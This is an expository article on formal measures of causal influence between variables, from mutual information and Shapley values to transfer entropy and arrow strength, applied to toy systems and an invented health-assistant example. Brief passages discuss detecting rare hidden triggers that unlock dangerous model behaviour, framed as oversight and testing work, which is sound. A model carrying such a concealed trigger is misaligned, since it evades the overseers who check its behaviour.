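# Formal measures of influence between variables and their use in AI oversight

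## Five ways to define one variable's influence on another

A measure of influence is a rule for deciding whether, or how strongly, one variable influences another. Statisticians, philosophers, economists and engineers have each written such rules for different purposes, and two rules can give different answers about the same system. People who oversee AI systems now borrow from all of these fields. Oversight covers any attempt by people, or tools acting for them, to predict, check, explain or limit what an AI system does. Much of it depends on determining whether one thing influenced another, such as whether a prompt influenced an answer or a training example influenced a behaviour.

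Suppose a user asks a health assistant, which runs on a language model, about a painkiller, and mentions in passing being a nurse. The assistant answers in full, although it often sends people to a doctor with a line or two. Did the mention influence the answer? Someone who asks this may want to know any of five things:

- whether knowing that a prompt contains the mention helps to guess what kind of answer follows (mutual information);
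- whether full answers would become more common if the operators added the mention to every prompt (average causal effect);
- whether this user, on this occasion, would have got the short reply without it (counterfactual dependence);
- what share of the credit the mention deserves, next to everything else in the prompt (Shapley value);
- how fast the chance of a full answer moves when the mention weighs very slightly more in the input (gradient sensitivity).

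### Structural causal models

All five definitions become exact once there is a model of how the variables are generated. The usual choice is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1990s. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as four things: background variables that come from outside the model, variables inside it, a function that computes each inside variable from its direct causes and its background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables, which may depend on one another. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these models to study what AI agents have reason to do. Its version is simpler because every variable has its own independent noise term, and that version is enough here.

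For the health assistant, let T be 1 if the question concerns a drug dose and 0 if it is more general. Let X be 1 if the prompt mentions nursing, and Y be 1 if the assistant answers in full. With invented numbers, and with each noise term U drawn evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the model is:

T = 1 if U_T < 0.25
X = 1 if U_X < 0.2 + 0.6T
Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.1X + 0.3T + 0.4XT

A thousand prompts then fall out, on average, like this:

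| Question | Mentions nursing | Prompts | Chance of a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Yes | 200 | 0.9 |
| Dose | No | 50 | 0.4 |
| General | Yes | 150 | 0.2 |
| General | No | 600 | 0.1 |

The causal graph of the model has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the second's function, so the arrows are T → X, T → Y and X → Y. For a language model, the noise in Y represents the random draws the program uses to pick each next word from the model's probabilities.

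An analyst who only observes this system sees that 210 of the 350 prompts that mention nursing get a full answer (60%), compared with 80 of the 650 prompts that don't mention it (12%). Part of that gap arises because nurses ask about doses more often, and dose questions get fuller answers whoever asks. The question's topic (T) is a confounder, a common cause of the mention (X) and the full answer (Y).

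An intervention removes this problem. Pearl's notation do(X=1) means that someone outside the system sets X to 1, which replaces the model's line for X with X = 1. The other lines stay the same, so dose questions remain a quarter of the total. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the contrast between observing and intervening with two dice, where X is their sum and Y their difference. Someone who sees that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show 1, so the difference is 0. If a player instead announces a sum of 2 regardless of what the dice show, the probability that the difference is 0 remains one in six.

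The five measures differ in whether they use observation or intervention. They also differ in whether they average over a population of cases or describe a single situation. The model represents all of the assistant's conversations when its three noise terms are random, and one particular conversation with one particular outcome when all three are fixed.

### Mutual information

Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, measured how much information gets through a noisy line by taking the information sent and subtracting the uncertainty about the message that remains once the signal has arrived. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) gives the example of a source that sends 1,000 zeros and ones a second, equally often, over a line that garbles one in a hundred. The receiver does not know which symbols are wrong, which leaves 81 bits a second of uncertainty, so 919 bits a second get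 through. Counting the correct symbols instead would give 990, but this method overstates what gets through. If the line were so noisy that its output was pure chance, half the symbols would still be correct by luck, and the count would be 500 bits a second even though the output carried no information about the message. The remaining uncertainty would then be the full 1,000 bits a second, so Shannon's measure gives zero.

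The remainder now goes by the name of mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ P(x,y) log₂ [ P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. H(Y) is the entropy of Y, −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), which measures how uncertain Y is. H(Y|X) is the average entropy of Y that remains after learning X. For the assistant, H(Y) is 0.87 bits and I(X;Y) is 0.18 bits, so knowing whether a prompt mentions nursing removes about a fifth of the uncertainty about the answer.

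Mutual information can be calculated from samples of X and Y alone, which is much of its appeal. But it is symmetric, because X carries exactly as much information about Y as Y does about X, so it can't show whether X influences Y, Y influences X, or neither influences the other. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) accept mutual information as a measure of causal strength when X → Y is the whole graph, since the dependence then has no other source. They reject it when X and Y have a common cause, because mutual information can then be above zero even with no arrow from X to Y.

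One fix is to compare only prompts of the same kind. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|T), measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows T. Here it is 0.045 bits, a quarter of the unconditional figure. Janzing and colleagues show that this measure can instead understate influence. If users mentioned nursing in every dose question and in no other question, X would be a copy of T. Someone who knew T would then learn nothing from X, so I(X;Y|T) would be zero however strongly the assistant reacted to the mention.

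Mutual information and channel capacity treat rare inputs differently. Mutual information weighs each value of X by how often it occurs, so it measures the influence X actually has. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs could produce through the same channel, so it measures the influence X could have. If a phrase unlocks dangerous behaviour but appears in only one prompt in a million, its presence has almost no mutual information with that behaviour, but the channel capacity between them may be large.

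### Average causal effect

The average causal effect is the difference an intervention makes to the expected value of Y:

ACE = E[Y | do(X=1)] − E[Y | do(X=0)]

If every prompt included the mention, a quarter of the questions would get a full answer with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.2, so the overall probability would be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375. If no prompt included it, the overall probability would be 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.175. The effect is 0.20, well under the 0.48 difference between the two groups of prompts in the raw traffic.

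Pearl's do-notation made the definition standard in computer science, but the ideas are older. Bareinboim and colleagues trace the idea of replacing an equation back to econometrics in the 1940s, and the notation for what would happen under a treatment back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman (1923) and Donald Rubin (1974).

The direct way to measure the effect is an experiment: add or remove the mention at random and count. Logs can stand in for the experiment if they record T and if the graph is right, because it is then legitimate to compare like with like and average over the kinds of question:

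P(Y | do(x)) = Σ P(t) P(Y | x, t)

The sum weights each value of T by its frequency in all prompts, whereas the raw comparison uses its frequency among prompts that contain the mention. The logs cannot confirm that the graph is right, so this has to be assumed. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat it as the defining feature of the subject that studying interventions requires assumptions beyond those that suffice for studying association.

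Averages also hide things. Janzing and colleagues object that the average causal effect registers a shift in the mean and misses any other change in the distribution. If a system prompt made half of a model's answers 200 words longer and the other half 200 words shorter, its average effect on length would be zero. The fuller comparison sets the whole distribution P(Y|do(x)) side by side for every value x. One way to condense it into a single number is a quantity that Janzing and colleagues discuss under the name information flow, which is mutual information recomputed for a world where an experimenter sets X, with the frequencies X usually has:

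I(X→Y) = Σ P(x) P(y|do(x)) log₂ [ P(y|do(x)) / Σ P(x′) P(y|do(x′)) ]

The outer sum is over x and y, and the inner sum is over x′. For the assistant, this gives 0.034 bits, so most of the 0.18 bits in the traffic come from the kind of question nurses ask.

### Counterfactual dependence

None of this shows what happened to the one user who mentioned being a nurse. The classic treatment of single cases is *Causation*, by the philosopher David Lewis (1973). Drawing on a remark of David Hume's, Lewis says that a later event depends causally on an earlier one if both occurred and the later one would not have occurred without the earlier one. He expressly leaves generalisations aside. To decide what would have happened, he considers the possible world that lacks the supposed cause but otherwise differs least from the actual one, and he admits that "differs least" is vague.

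A structural causal model makes it precise. The nearest alternative is the one with the same noise and a different X. Write Y_x(u) for the value Y takes when someone sets X to x and the noise terms have the values u. If X was in fact x, then Y depends counterfactually on X in that situation when, for some other value x′,

Y_x(u) ≠ Y_x′(u)

Everitt and colleagues use the same comparison to define an AI system's response. A policy responds to a variable if intervening on the variable changes the decision for at least one setting of the noise.

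Suppose a dose question includes the mention, and the assistant answers in full whenever U_Y is below 0.9. Without the mention, the cut-off would have been 0.4. If U_Y was 0.6, the user got the full answer because of the mention, but if it was 0.3, the user would have got it anyway. The prompt and answer are the same in both cases, so someone who cannot see U_Y can only calculate the probability that the mention made the difference. Given a full answer, U_Y is below 0.9, and the interval from 0.4 to 0.9 is five ninths of that range, so the probability is about 56%. Bareinboim and colleagues call this kind of quantity the probability of necessity.

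Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, observes that research into the inner workings of neural networks takes Lewis's theory for granted. In a typical study, researchers run a model on "The managers" and record the value of one internal component. They then run the model on "The manager", replace the component's value with the recorded one, and measure how far the model's preference for the next word shifts from "is" towards "are". Lewis, though, distinguished dependence from causation. On Lewis's account, a chain of dependences may link a cause to its effect even if the effect would have happened without that cause. Under overdetermination, where several factors are each enough for the outcome, the outcome does not depend on any one of them.

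Counterfactual dependence requires more information to compute than the other definitions because it needs a full causal model, including the functions and the noise. Such a model is usually unavailable for patients or markets, but anyone who has a language model's weights and the record of its random draws can replay a conversation with one phrase removed.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley was concerned with games in which players gain by joining forces, and with what each could reasonably expect from the proceeds. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, restates a definition from 1953. Let the players arrive in random order, all orders equally likely, and credit each with what the group gains at the moment of that player's arrival. The average credit is the player's value:

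φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of players, the sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i, and |S| is the size of the group. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The value function v gives the amount each group achieves alone.

In one of Shapley's examples, players own single gloves and a pair is worth a dollar. With one left glove and two right gloves, each owned by a different player, the left glove's owner completes a pair unless they arrive first, and so gets two thirds of a dollar. A right glove's owner completes a pair only by arriving second, after the left glove's owner. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so each of them gets a sixth of a dollar. Under perfect competition, the right gloves would sell for nothing because there are more of them than left gloves.

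The Shapley value is well regarded because it has been proved to be the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) lists the four usual ones.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what all the players achieve together.
- Symmetry: players who contribute equally to every group receive equal shares.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything receives nothing.
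- Additivity: if two games are added together, so are the shares.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists only three axioms because its efficiency axiom also covers null players, who make no difference to any group's worth. The axiom requires the shares within a group to add up to the group's worth whenever every player outside it is null. Adding a null player to such a group doesn't change its worth, so that player's share must be zero.

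In the assistant example, the two players are the mention and the dose question, and v is the chance of a full answer when only the listed features are present. That chance is 0.1 with neither, 0.2 with the mention alone, 0.4 with the dose question alone, and 0.9 with both. The mention adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.3. The dose question's share, calculated the same way, is 0.5. The two shares add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

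The axioms constrain how a total is divided into shares, and none of them concerns causation, so any causal meaning the shares have must come from v. In Shapley's games, v(S) is the amount the group S can be sure of winning whatever the others do. But when the factors are features of a prompt, the analyst must choose what replaces an "absent" feature, and different choices can reverse the conclusion, as a later section on university admissions shows. The shares are also hard to compute, because the formula requires v for every subset of the factors, and twenty factors have over a million subsets.

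### Gradient sensitivity

The last measure is a partial derivative. For an output f that varies smoothly with its inputs,

∂f/∂x_i = the limit of [ f(x with x_i raised by h) − f(x) ] / h, as h shrinks to zero

Scientists who run large numerical models have long used such derivatives to find which uncertain parameter matters most near a chosen setting, a practice called local sensitivity analysis. The method requires only that the model be differentiable. It takes very little compute with neural networks, because backpropagation, the procedure used to train them, gives the derivative with respect to every input in one pass.

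The assistant's answer is either 0 or 1, so we differentiate the probability p = 0.1 + 0.1x + 0.3t + 0.4xt. Its derivative with respect to x is 0.1 + 0.4t, which is 0.5 for a dose question and 0.1 for any other. A prompt either contains the mention or does not, so x cannot change slightly. But language models turn words into lists of numbers, and analysts take derivatives with respect to those numbers.

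With t fixed, p is a straight line in x, so the derivative equals the effect of changing x from 0 to 1. On a curve, the two can differ greatly, because a derivative measures the slope at a single point. In linear models, the derivative is the same everywhere, and Janzing and colleagues note that its square is the fraction of the variance of Y that X causes, provided that both variables have variance 1 and X is independent of Y's other causes.

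Partial derivatives are also connected to the Shapley value. For games with infinitely many tiny players, who contribute quantities of land or labour, Shapley gives a formula that averages partial derivatives along the straight line from zero to the full amounts. When x and t rise together from 0 to 1, the partial derivative of p with respect to x, 0.1 + 0.4t, averages 0.3, and the one with respect to t, 0.3 + 0.4x, averages 0.5. These are the same shares found above. Machine-learning researchers call this averaging integrated gradients.

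### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels by what is needed to answer them. The short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives a typical activity and a formula for each level: seeing, P(y|x), for association; doing, P(y|do(x)), for intervention; and imagining or looking back, P(y_x | x′, y′), for counterfactuals. The last formula is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. A model that can be used to answer questions at one level can also be used to answer those at lower levels, but it may not be enough to answer those at higher levels.

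Mutual information is associational, the average causal effect and information flow are interventional, and Lewis's dependence is counterfactual. The Shapley value's level depends on its value function, and a gradient's level depends on what the function represents. A gradient through a language model describes what would happen if someone altered the input, while a gradient through a statistical model of hospital records describes associations in the records, which may tell us nothing about medicine.

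Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented drug that looks different at each of the three levels. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps them and harms everybody else, and doctors mostly prescribe it when they see a symptom that only resistant patients show. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. If everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. Counterfactual results support the doctors' choices, since the drug would have saved about 2% of the untreated patients who died and killed about 90% of the untreated patients who lived.

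In general, no amount of data at a lower level can make up for the missing information. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which shows that for almost every structural causal model there is another that matches it on everything at one level but differs at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. Exceptions do exist. For instance, if Y simply copies X, experiments determine the counterfactuals too.

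The step from experiments to counterfactuals is less familiar, and two models of a treatment illustrate it. In both, a coin toss decides who gets treated. In one model, a second toss decides who recovers, and the treatment has no effect. In the other, heads on the second toss means that treated patients recover and untreated patients die, and tails means the reverse. Half of each group recovers under either model, so no trial, however large, could distinguish them. But a treated patient who died would have died anyway under the model where the treatment has no effect, and would have lived without the treatment under the other.

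The health assistant has the same gap. Suppose that, for dose questions without the mention, the program answered in full when U_Y is above 0.6 instead of below 0.4. Every percentage in the table and every experimental result would stay the same, but the chance that the mention made the difference for our nurse would rise from five ninths to two thirds.

Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, but assumptions must supply what the data lack, as the graph did when the logs stood in for an experiment. Bareinboim (2025) therefore describes the task as having three inputs: the query, the data, and a model that states the assumptions. What overseers can infer depends largely on their access. Conversation logs alone are associational data, permission to send prompts allows experiments, and having the weights and the random draws allows replays. Overseers can replay only the machine's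 side of the conversation, so an answer's effect on the person who read it remains as hard to establish as effects in medicine.

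## Four two-input systems on which the measures disagree

For the health assistant, every measure that averages over conversations was above zero, and the measures differed only in size. On other systems, some of these measures are zero while others are not. Each of the four systems below has two binary inputs, X and Z, and one binary output, Y. The inputs are random, and together they determine Y. The question is how much X influences Y in each system.

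Mutual information and the average causal effect summarize all cases. The other three measures describe a single case, so each system comes with one pair of values for X and Z at which to compute them. For the Shapley values, v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the others take random values drawn with their usual frequencies. If S is empty, v(S) is the average output, so the two Shapley values add up to the actual output minus the average. Computing the gradient requires a formula that is also defined for inputs between 0 and 1.

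### Exclusive or

X and Z are independent fair coins, and Y is their exclusive or (X xor Z), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Whatever X is, Y is 1 half the time, so H(Y) and H(Y|X) are both 1 bit and I(X;Y) is 0. Setting X from outside doesn't change the average of Y either, so the average causal effect is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. But someone who knows Z can work out Y exactly from X, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit, and flipping X while Z stays fixed always flips Y.

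When X = 1 and Z = 0, Y is 1. The average output is 1/2. Fixing only X or only Z at its value leaves the average at 1/2, and fixing both raises it to 1. Fixing X adds 0 if X is fixed first and 1/2 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is the average of these, 1/4. Z's Shapley value is also 1/4.

The gradient depends on which formula extends XOR from bits to real numbers. Both x + z − 2xz and (x − z)² give the right output for all four pairs of bits. Their derivatives with respect to x are 1 − 2z and 2(x − z), which equal 1 and 2 in the chosen case (x = 1, z = 0). At (0,0) they equal 1 and 0, so the second formula's derivative is zero even though flipping X would flip the output. A network trained only on bits could learn either formula.

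### A common cause

Now Z is a fair coin, and X and Y both copy it. Knowing X is enough to know Y, so I(X;Y) is 1 bit, the most that two bits can share. Once Z is known, X adds no information about Y, so I(X;Y|Z) is 0. Setting X by experiment doesn't change Y, which still copies Z, so the average effect is 0. In the case where all three variables are 1, Y would still be 1 if X were 0. For the Shapley values in that case, the average output starts at 1/2, and fixing Z at 1 raises it to 1 whether or not X is also fixed. X's Shapley value is therefore 0 and Z's is 1/2. The formula for Y is z, so its derivative with respect to x is 0.

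The last two results rely on knowing the formula. An analyst with only data could fit y = x just as well and would find a gradient of 1. Other value functions for correlated inputs would also give X a share, a problem that comes up again with university admissions.

### Two sufficient causes

X and Z are again independent fair coins. Y is 1 if either is 1, and in the case of interest X and Z are both 1. Y is 1 in three quarters of all cases, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If X is 1, Y is certain. If X is 0, Y copies Z and has an entropy of 1 bit. H(Y|X) is therefore 0.5 bits and I(X;Y) is 0.31 bits. Given Z, X is informative about Y only when Z is 0, so I(X;Y|Z) is 0.5 bits. The average effect of X on Y is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

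With both inputs on, switching X off changes nothing, because Z is enough. This is overdetermination, and a later section on failures in teams covers formal treatments of it. X's Shapley value is still positive, at 1/8, which is the average of 1/4 and 0. X raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second. The derivative of x + z − xz with respect to x is 1 − z, which is 0 here because z = 1.

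*Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* (2021) defines the influence of a bit as the probability that flipping it changes the output, when all input combinations are equally likely. This measure from computer science averages counterfactual dependence over cases. For "or", X's influence on Y is 1/2, the same as its average effect, because turning X on never turns Y off. For exclusive or, X's influence is 1, but its average effect is 0 because turning X on turns Y off as often as it turns Y on.

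### A rare trigger

Finally, X is a trigger that is on in one case in a thousand, Y copies it, and Z is a fair coin that does nothing. Knowing X removes all uncertainty about Y, but there was hardly any to remove:

H(Y) = 0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) = 0.0100 + 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

The trigger's average effect on Y is 1, the largest possible. When the trigger is on, Y depends on it counterfactually, the trigger's Shapley value is 1 − 0.001 = 0.999, and the gradient is 1.

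| | Exclusive or | Common cause | Or | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Y = X xor Z | X = Z, Y = Z | Y = X or Z | Y = X |
| Case (X, Z) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| I(X;Y), bits | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.011 |
| I(X;Y\|Z), bits | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.011 |
| Average causal effect | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Counterfactual dependence | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Shapley value of X | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 0.999 |
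| Gradient | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mutual information is highest for the common cause, where X has no effect on the output, and lowest for exclusive or, where changing X always changes the output. Part of the disagreement comes from mixing two older ideas, sufficiency (whether a cause is enough to produce its effect) and necessity (whether the effect requires it). *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) compares twelve measures from different fields, finds that several are identical, and traces most of them to these two ideas. The trigger is both sufficient and necessary for the output, but X = 1 in the "or" system is only sufficient.

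### Postulates for causal strength

Whether two variables are independent has one accepted definition, but, as *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) points out, no single number for how strongly they depend on each other is accepted everywhere. Janzing and colleagues therefore began with the properties they wanted from a measure of an arrow's strength:

- If an arrow has zero strength, the graph without it still fits the data, in the sense that every independence the smaller graph implies actually holds.
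- If X → Y is the whole graph, the strength is I(X;Y).
- The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes. They call this locality.
- The strength is at least I(X;Y|Z), where Z stands for all of Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength as a whole, so does every smaller set within it.

They do not claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy all five, but the list excludes the usual candidates. The average effect fails on exclusive or because it is 0 there, which wrongly implies that the arrow X → Y could be deleted. Without that arrow, X would reveal nothing about Y to someone who knows Z, but in fact it reveals everything. Mutual information fails on the common cause because it is 1 bit even though there is no arrow from X to Y.

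### Transfer entropy

For variables that change over time, a popular candidate is transfer entropy. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, starts from the problem that two series can share information because of a common history or common inputs, without either sending anything to the other. Schreiber's remedy is to ask how much the past of X helps to predict Y for someone who already knows Y's own past:

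T(X→Y) = I(past of X; Y now | past of Y)

Janzing and colleagues reject transfer entropy because of a case in which each of two series copies the other's previous value. Y's current value equals X's value one step ago, which equals Y's value two steps ago. Y's own past therefore predicts it perfectly, and transfer entropy from X to Y is 0, although X alone determines Y at every step. They admit that the example is a little unfair, since no amount of observation could distinguish it from two series that never interact, so they add copying errors that make the interaction detectable. When one copy in a hundred is wrong, transfer entropy is only 0.06 bits, while their own measure gives 0.92, the same as the rate per symbol on Shannon's noisy line. As errors become rarer, transfer entropy falls towards 0 and their measure rises towards 1.

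Transfer entropy can also be too high. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, consider a series Y whose next value is the exclusive or of its own last value and the last value of X, a series of coin tosses. Transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, although neither series' past alone helps predict Y's next value. Swapping the roles of the two pasts in the calculation attributes the whole bit to Y's past instead. If X and Y are both coin tosses and their exclusive or determines a third series, Z, the transfer entropy from X to Z and from Y to Z is 0.

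They blame a common misreading of conditional mutual information, which people take to be what X and Y share once the influence of Z has been subtracted. Conditioning does remove the information that X and Z both carry about Y (redundant information), but it adds the information that only the two together carry (synergistic information):

I(X;Y) = redundant + unique to X
I(X;Y|Z) = unique to X + synergistic

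Because none of these parts can be negative, the table determines the split for two of the systems. The single bit is all synergistic for exclusive or and all redundant for the common cause. For "or", the two sums are 0.31 and 0.5, which do not determine the split, and James and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the unique part. *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (2024) proposes a generalisation of transfer entropy for such cases, on the grounds that synergistic information belongs to the group of sources and not to any one of them.

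### Information flow

Information flow is the mutual information that remains between X and Y when an experimenter sets X with its usual frequencies, so it avoids the common-cause error. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) therefore uses it to measure causal effect and keeps transfer entropy for measuring information transfer. *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (2021) uses it to explain a classifier by measuring how much learned concepts influence the output, and cites an earlier argument that it captures complex, nonlinear dependence better than the average effect. Information flow does improve on the average effect when an input changes only the spread of the output, but for exclusive or it is 0, because setting X leaves the distribution of Y unchanged.

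In a conditional version of the measure, the experimenter also sets Z, and the result for exclusive or is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues have two objections to this version. First, it violates locality, because the result can depend on whether Z causes X or X causes Z, even when the data are identical and Y responds in the same way. Second, if X copies Z, setting Z also fixes X, so the measured flow is zero.

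### Cutting an arrow

Their own measure treats the arrow from X to Y as a wire. Someone cuts the wire and feeds the loose end with random values that have X's usual frequencies but no connection to anything else. X and Z carry on as before, and only Y receives the wrong signal:

P_cut(x,y,z) = P(x,z) Σ P(x′) P(y|x′,z)

The sum runs over x′. The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the old distribution and the new one:

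C(X→Y) = Σ P(x,y,z) log₂ [ P(x,y,z) / P_cut(x,y,z) ]

Relative entropy is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode data from one distribution with a code designed for another. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the cut with a vaccine that often fails in older people, who also ask for it most. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes. The arrow's strength measures how much the pattern of infections would then differ from the current one.

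The strength of the arrow from X to Y provably equals I(X;Y|Z) plus a second term, which is zero if X and Z are independent. The inputs are independent in the exclusive-or and "or" systems, so the strengths there equal the conditional mutual information, 1 bit and 0.5 bits. In the health assistant, the inputs are dependent, and the arrow from the nursing mention to the answer has a strength of 0.087 bits, of which 0.045 is conditional mutual information and 0.042 is the second term.

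In an extreme case, X copies Z and Y is still their exclusive or. Y is then always 0, so mutual information, conditional mutual information, the average effect and both versions of information flow are all 0. Yet the arrow from X to Y keeps Y at 0. Without it, four combinations of X, Y and Z would be equally likely instead of two, so the arrow's strength is log₂(4/2) = 1 bit.

An analyst can estimate the measure from data by first estimating P(y|x,z), but that takes very large samples or strong assumptions, especially when the variables are continuous. If the analyst has the function that produces Y, a more direct method is to shuffle the recorded values of X among the cases, recompute Y, and compare the resulting data with the original. Anyone who can run an AI model has this function for the model's own output.

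The measure also has peculiarities. Suppose that three wires carry copies of the same bit and the output follows the majority. Cutting any one wire changes nothing, so each has zero strength, although all three together have a strength of 1 bit. Counterfactual dependence also fails to detect redundant influence of this kind. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) raises a different difficulty. A contraceptive pill may raise the risk of thrombosis directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pill would not change the risk, but no set of arrows could have a strength that reflected this, because the last postulate rules out zero strength for a set that contains arrows with nonzero strength.

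Researchers still use the measure to decide which arrows matter. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) fits a graph with every possible arrow to social survey data, then computes each arrow's strength for a baseline and for each country.

### Actual and potential influence

The rare trigger's strength is still only 0.011 bits when measured by cutting the arrow, because nearly all the values that arrive at the loose end are 0, just as before the cut. Channel capacity allows X's values to have any frequencies, and the trigger would convey 1 bit if it were on half the time. Its potential influence is therefore about ninety times its actual influence.

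Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information because it reflects the changes in X that happen often, and because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. Neither reason matters much when testing a model for hidden triggers, because the tester can supply a suspected trigger as often as necessary. But the tester doesn't know the actual trigger, and nobody can compute a maximum over all inputs without knowing which inputs matter.

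An intermediate option is to fix the frequencies in advance. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) uses effective information, for which the experimenter makes every value of the source equally likely. This measure also gives the trigger 1 bit. For exclusive or, both effective information and capacity give X 0 bits, because when Z is random the output carries no information about X, whatever the frequencies of X.

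Schamberg and colleagues look at each value of the cause separately. Winning the lottery greatly changes what a person spends, but so few people win that the lottery and spending share almost no information. Their "specific total effect" measures how far setting X to one particular value moves the distribution of Y from its natural course:

STE(x→Y) = Σ P(y|do(x)) log₂ [ P(y|do(x)) / Σ P(x′) P(y|do(x′)) ]

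The outer sum is over y, and the inner sum is over x′. For the trigger system, the measure is 9.97 bits for switching the trigger on and 0.0014 bits for leaving it off. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is again the information flow of 0.011 bits. Reporting both figures loses nothing, and an overseer would want the larger one.

### Later combinations of information and intervention

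Ay, who helped invent information flow, later looked for a version that needs no intervention. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) groups together all values of X that are interchangeable in the mechanism that produces Y, then computes mutual information from the groups alone. With a common cause, the mechanism does not depend on X, so there is only one group and X gets 0 bits. Z gets the whole bit, and the total stays the same. But even a rare dependence on X puts its values in different groups. If the mechanism used X instead of Z once in a million cases, the two values of X would form separate groups, and X would get the whole bit back.

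Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, want to know which variable gives someone the most control over an outcome. In their example, an ice-cream shop's sales depend on the weather and on advertising, and the number of people wearing shorts also depends on the weather. Shorts share 0.56 bits with sales and advertising only 0.41, so a shopkeeper guided by mutual information would try to get people into shorts. Causal information gain compares the uncertainty about Y before and after an intervention:

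I_c = H(Y) − Σ q(x) H(Y|do(X=x))

Here q(x) is how often the experimenter plans to set X to x. The gain is 0 for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising.

The measure corrects the error about common causes, but unlike ordinary information, it can be negative, as *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) proves. In the "or" system, always setting X to 0 makes Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, which raises its entropy from 0.81 bits to 1, so the gain is −0.19. The measure also combines two effects of an intervention. For the health assistant, placing the mention at random, but as often as it usually occurs, gives a gain of 0.10 bits, of which only 0.034 is information flow. The rest arises because the mention no longer coincides with dose questions, which makes full answers rarer and so easier to predict, even without seeing where the mentions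 are.

Differences in entropy can miss a strong effect. Schamberg and colleagues give an example in which Y is 1 in 20% of cases and setting X to 1 raises this to 80%. Y is equally uncertain at both probabilities, so the difference in entropy is 0. Their own measure gives 1.2 bits.

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that separates what a variable adds from what it passes on. In the paper's example, a delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C, and the measure credits B only with the delay it adds to what it inherited from A. The calculation writes the outcome as a function of every variable's noise term, measures how much knowing each term reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and averages over all orders in which the terms could become known, as Shapley did. If Y copies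 X and X copies Z, X contributes nothing to Y and Z contributes everything, although the arrow from X to Y has full strength.

For exclusive or, each input contributes (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 bit, so the two inputs share the synergistic bit equally. However, the result depends on the functions in the model, which may be impossible to determine by experiment. If Z is hidden, Y = X xor Z and Y = Z are as hard to tell apart as the two coin-toss models of a treatment in the previous section, yet X contributes half a bit in the first and nothing in the second. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues defend this with the example of encryption. Combining a message with a random secret key by exclusive or produces text that looks like noise to anyone without the key, but the message still contributed to that text, as anyone who later obtains the key can confirm.

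The table gives the results for X in bits. Every row uses X's usual frequency except the one for channel capacity, which assumes that an experimenter sets X.

| | Exclusive or | Common cause | Or | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.011 |
| Arrow strength | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.011 |
| Channel capacity | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Causal information gain | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.011 |
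| Intrinsic causal contribution | 0.5 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.011 |

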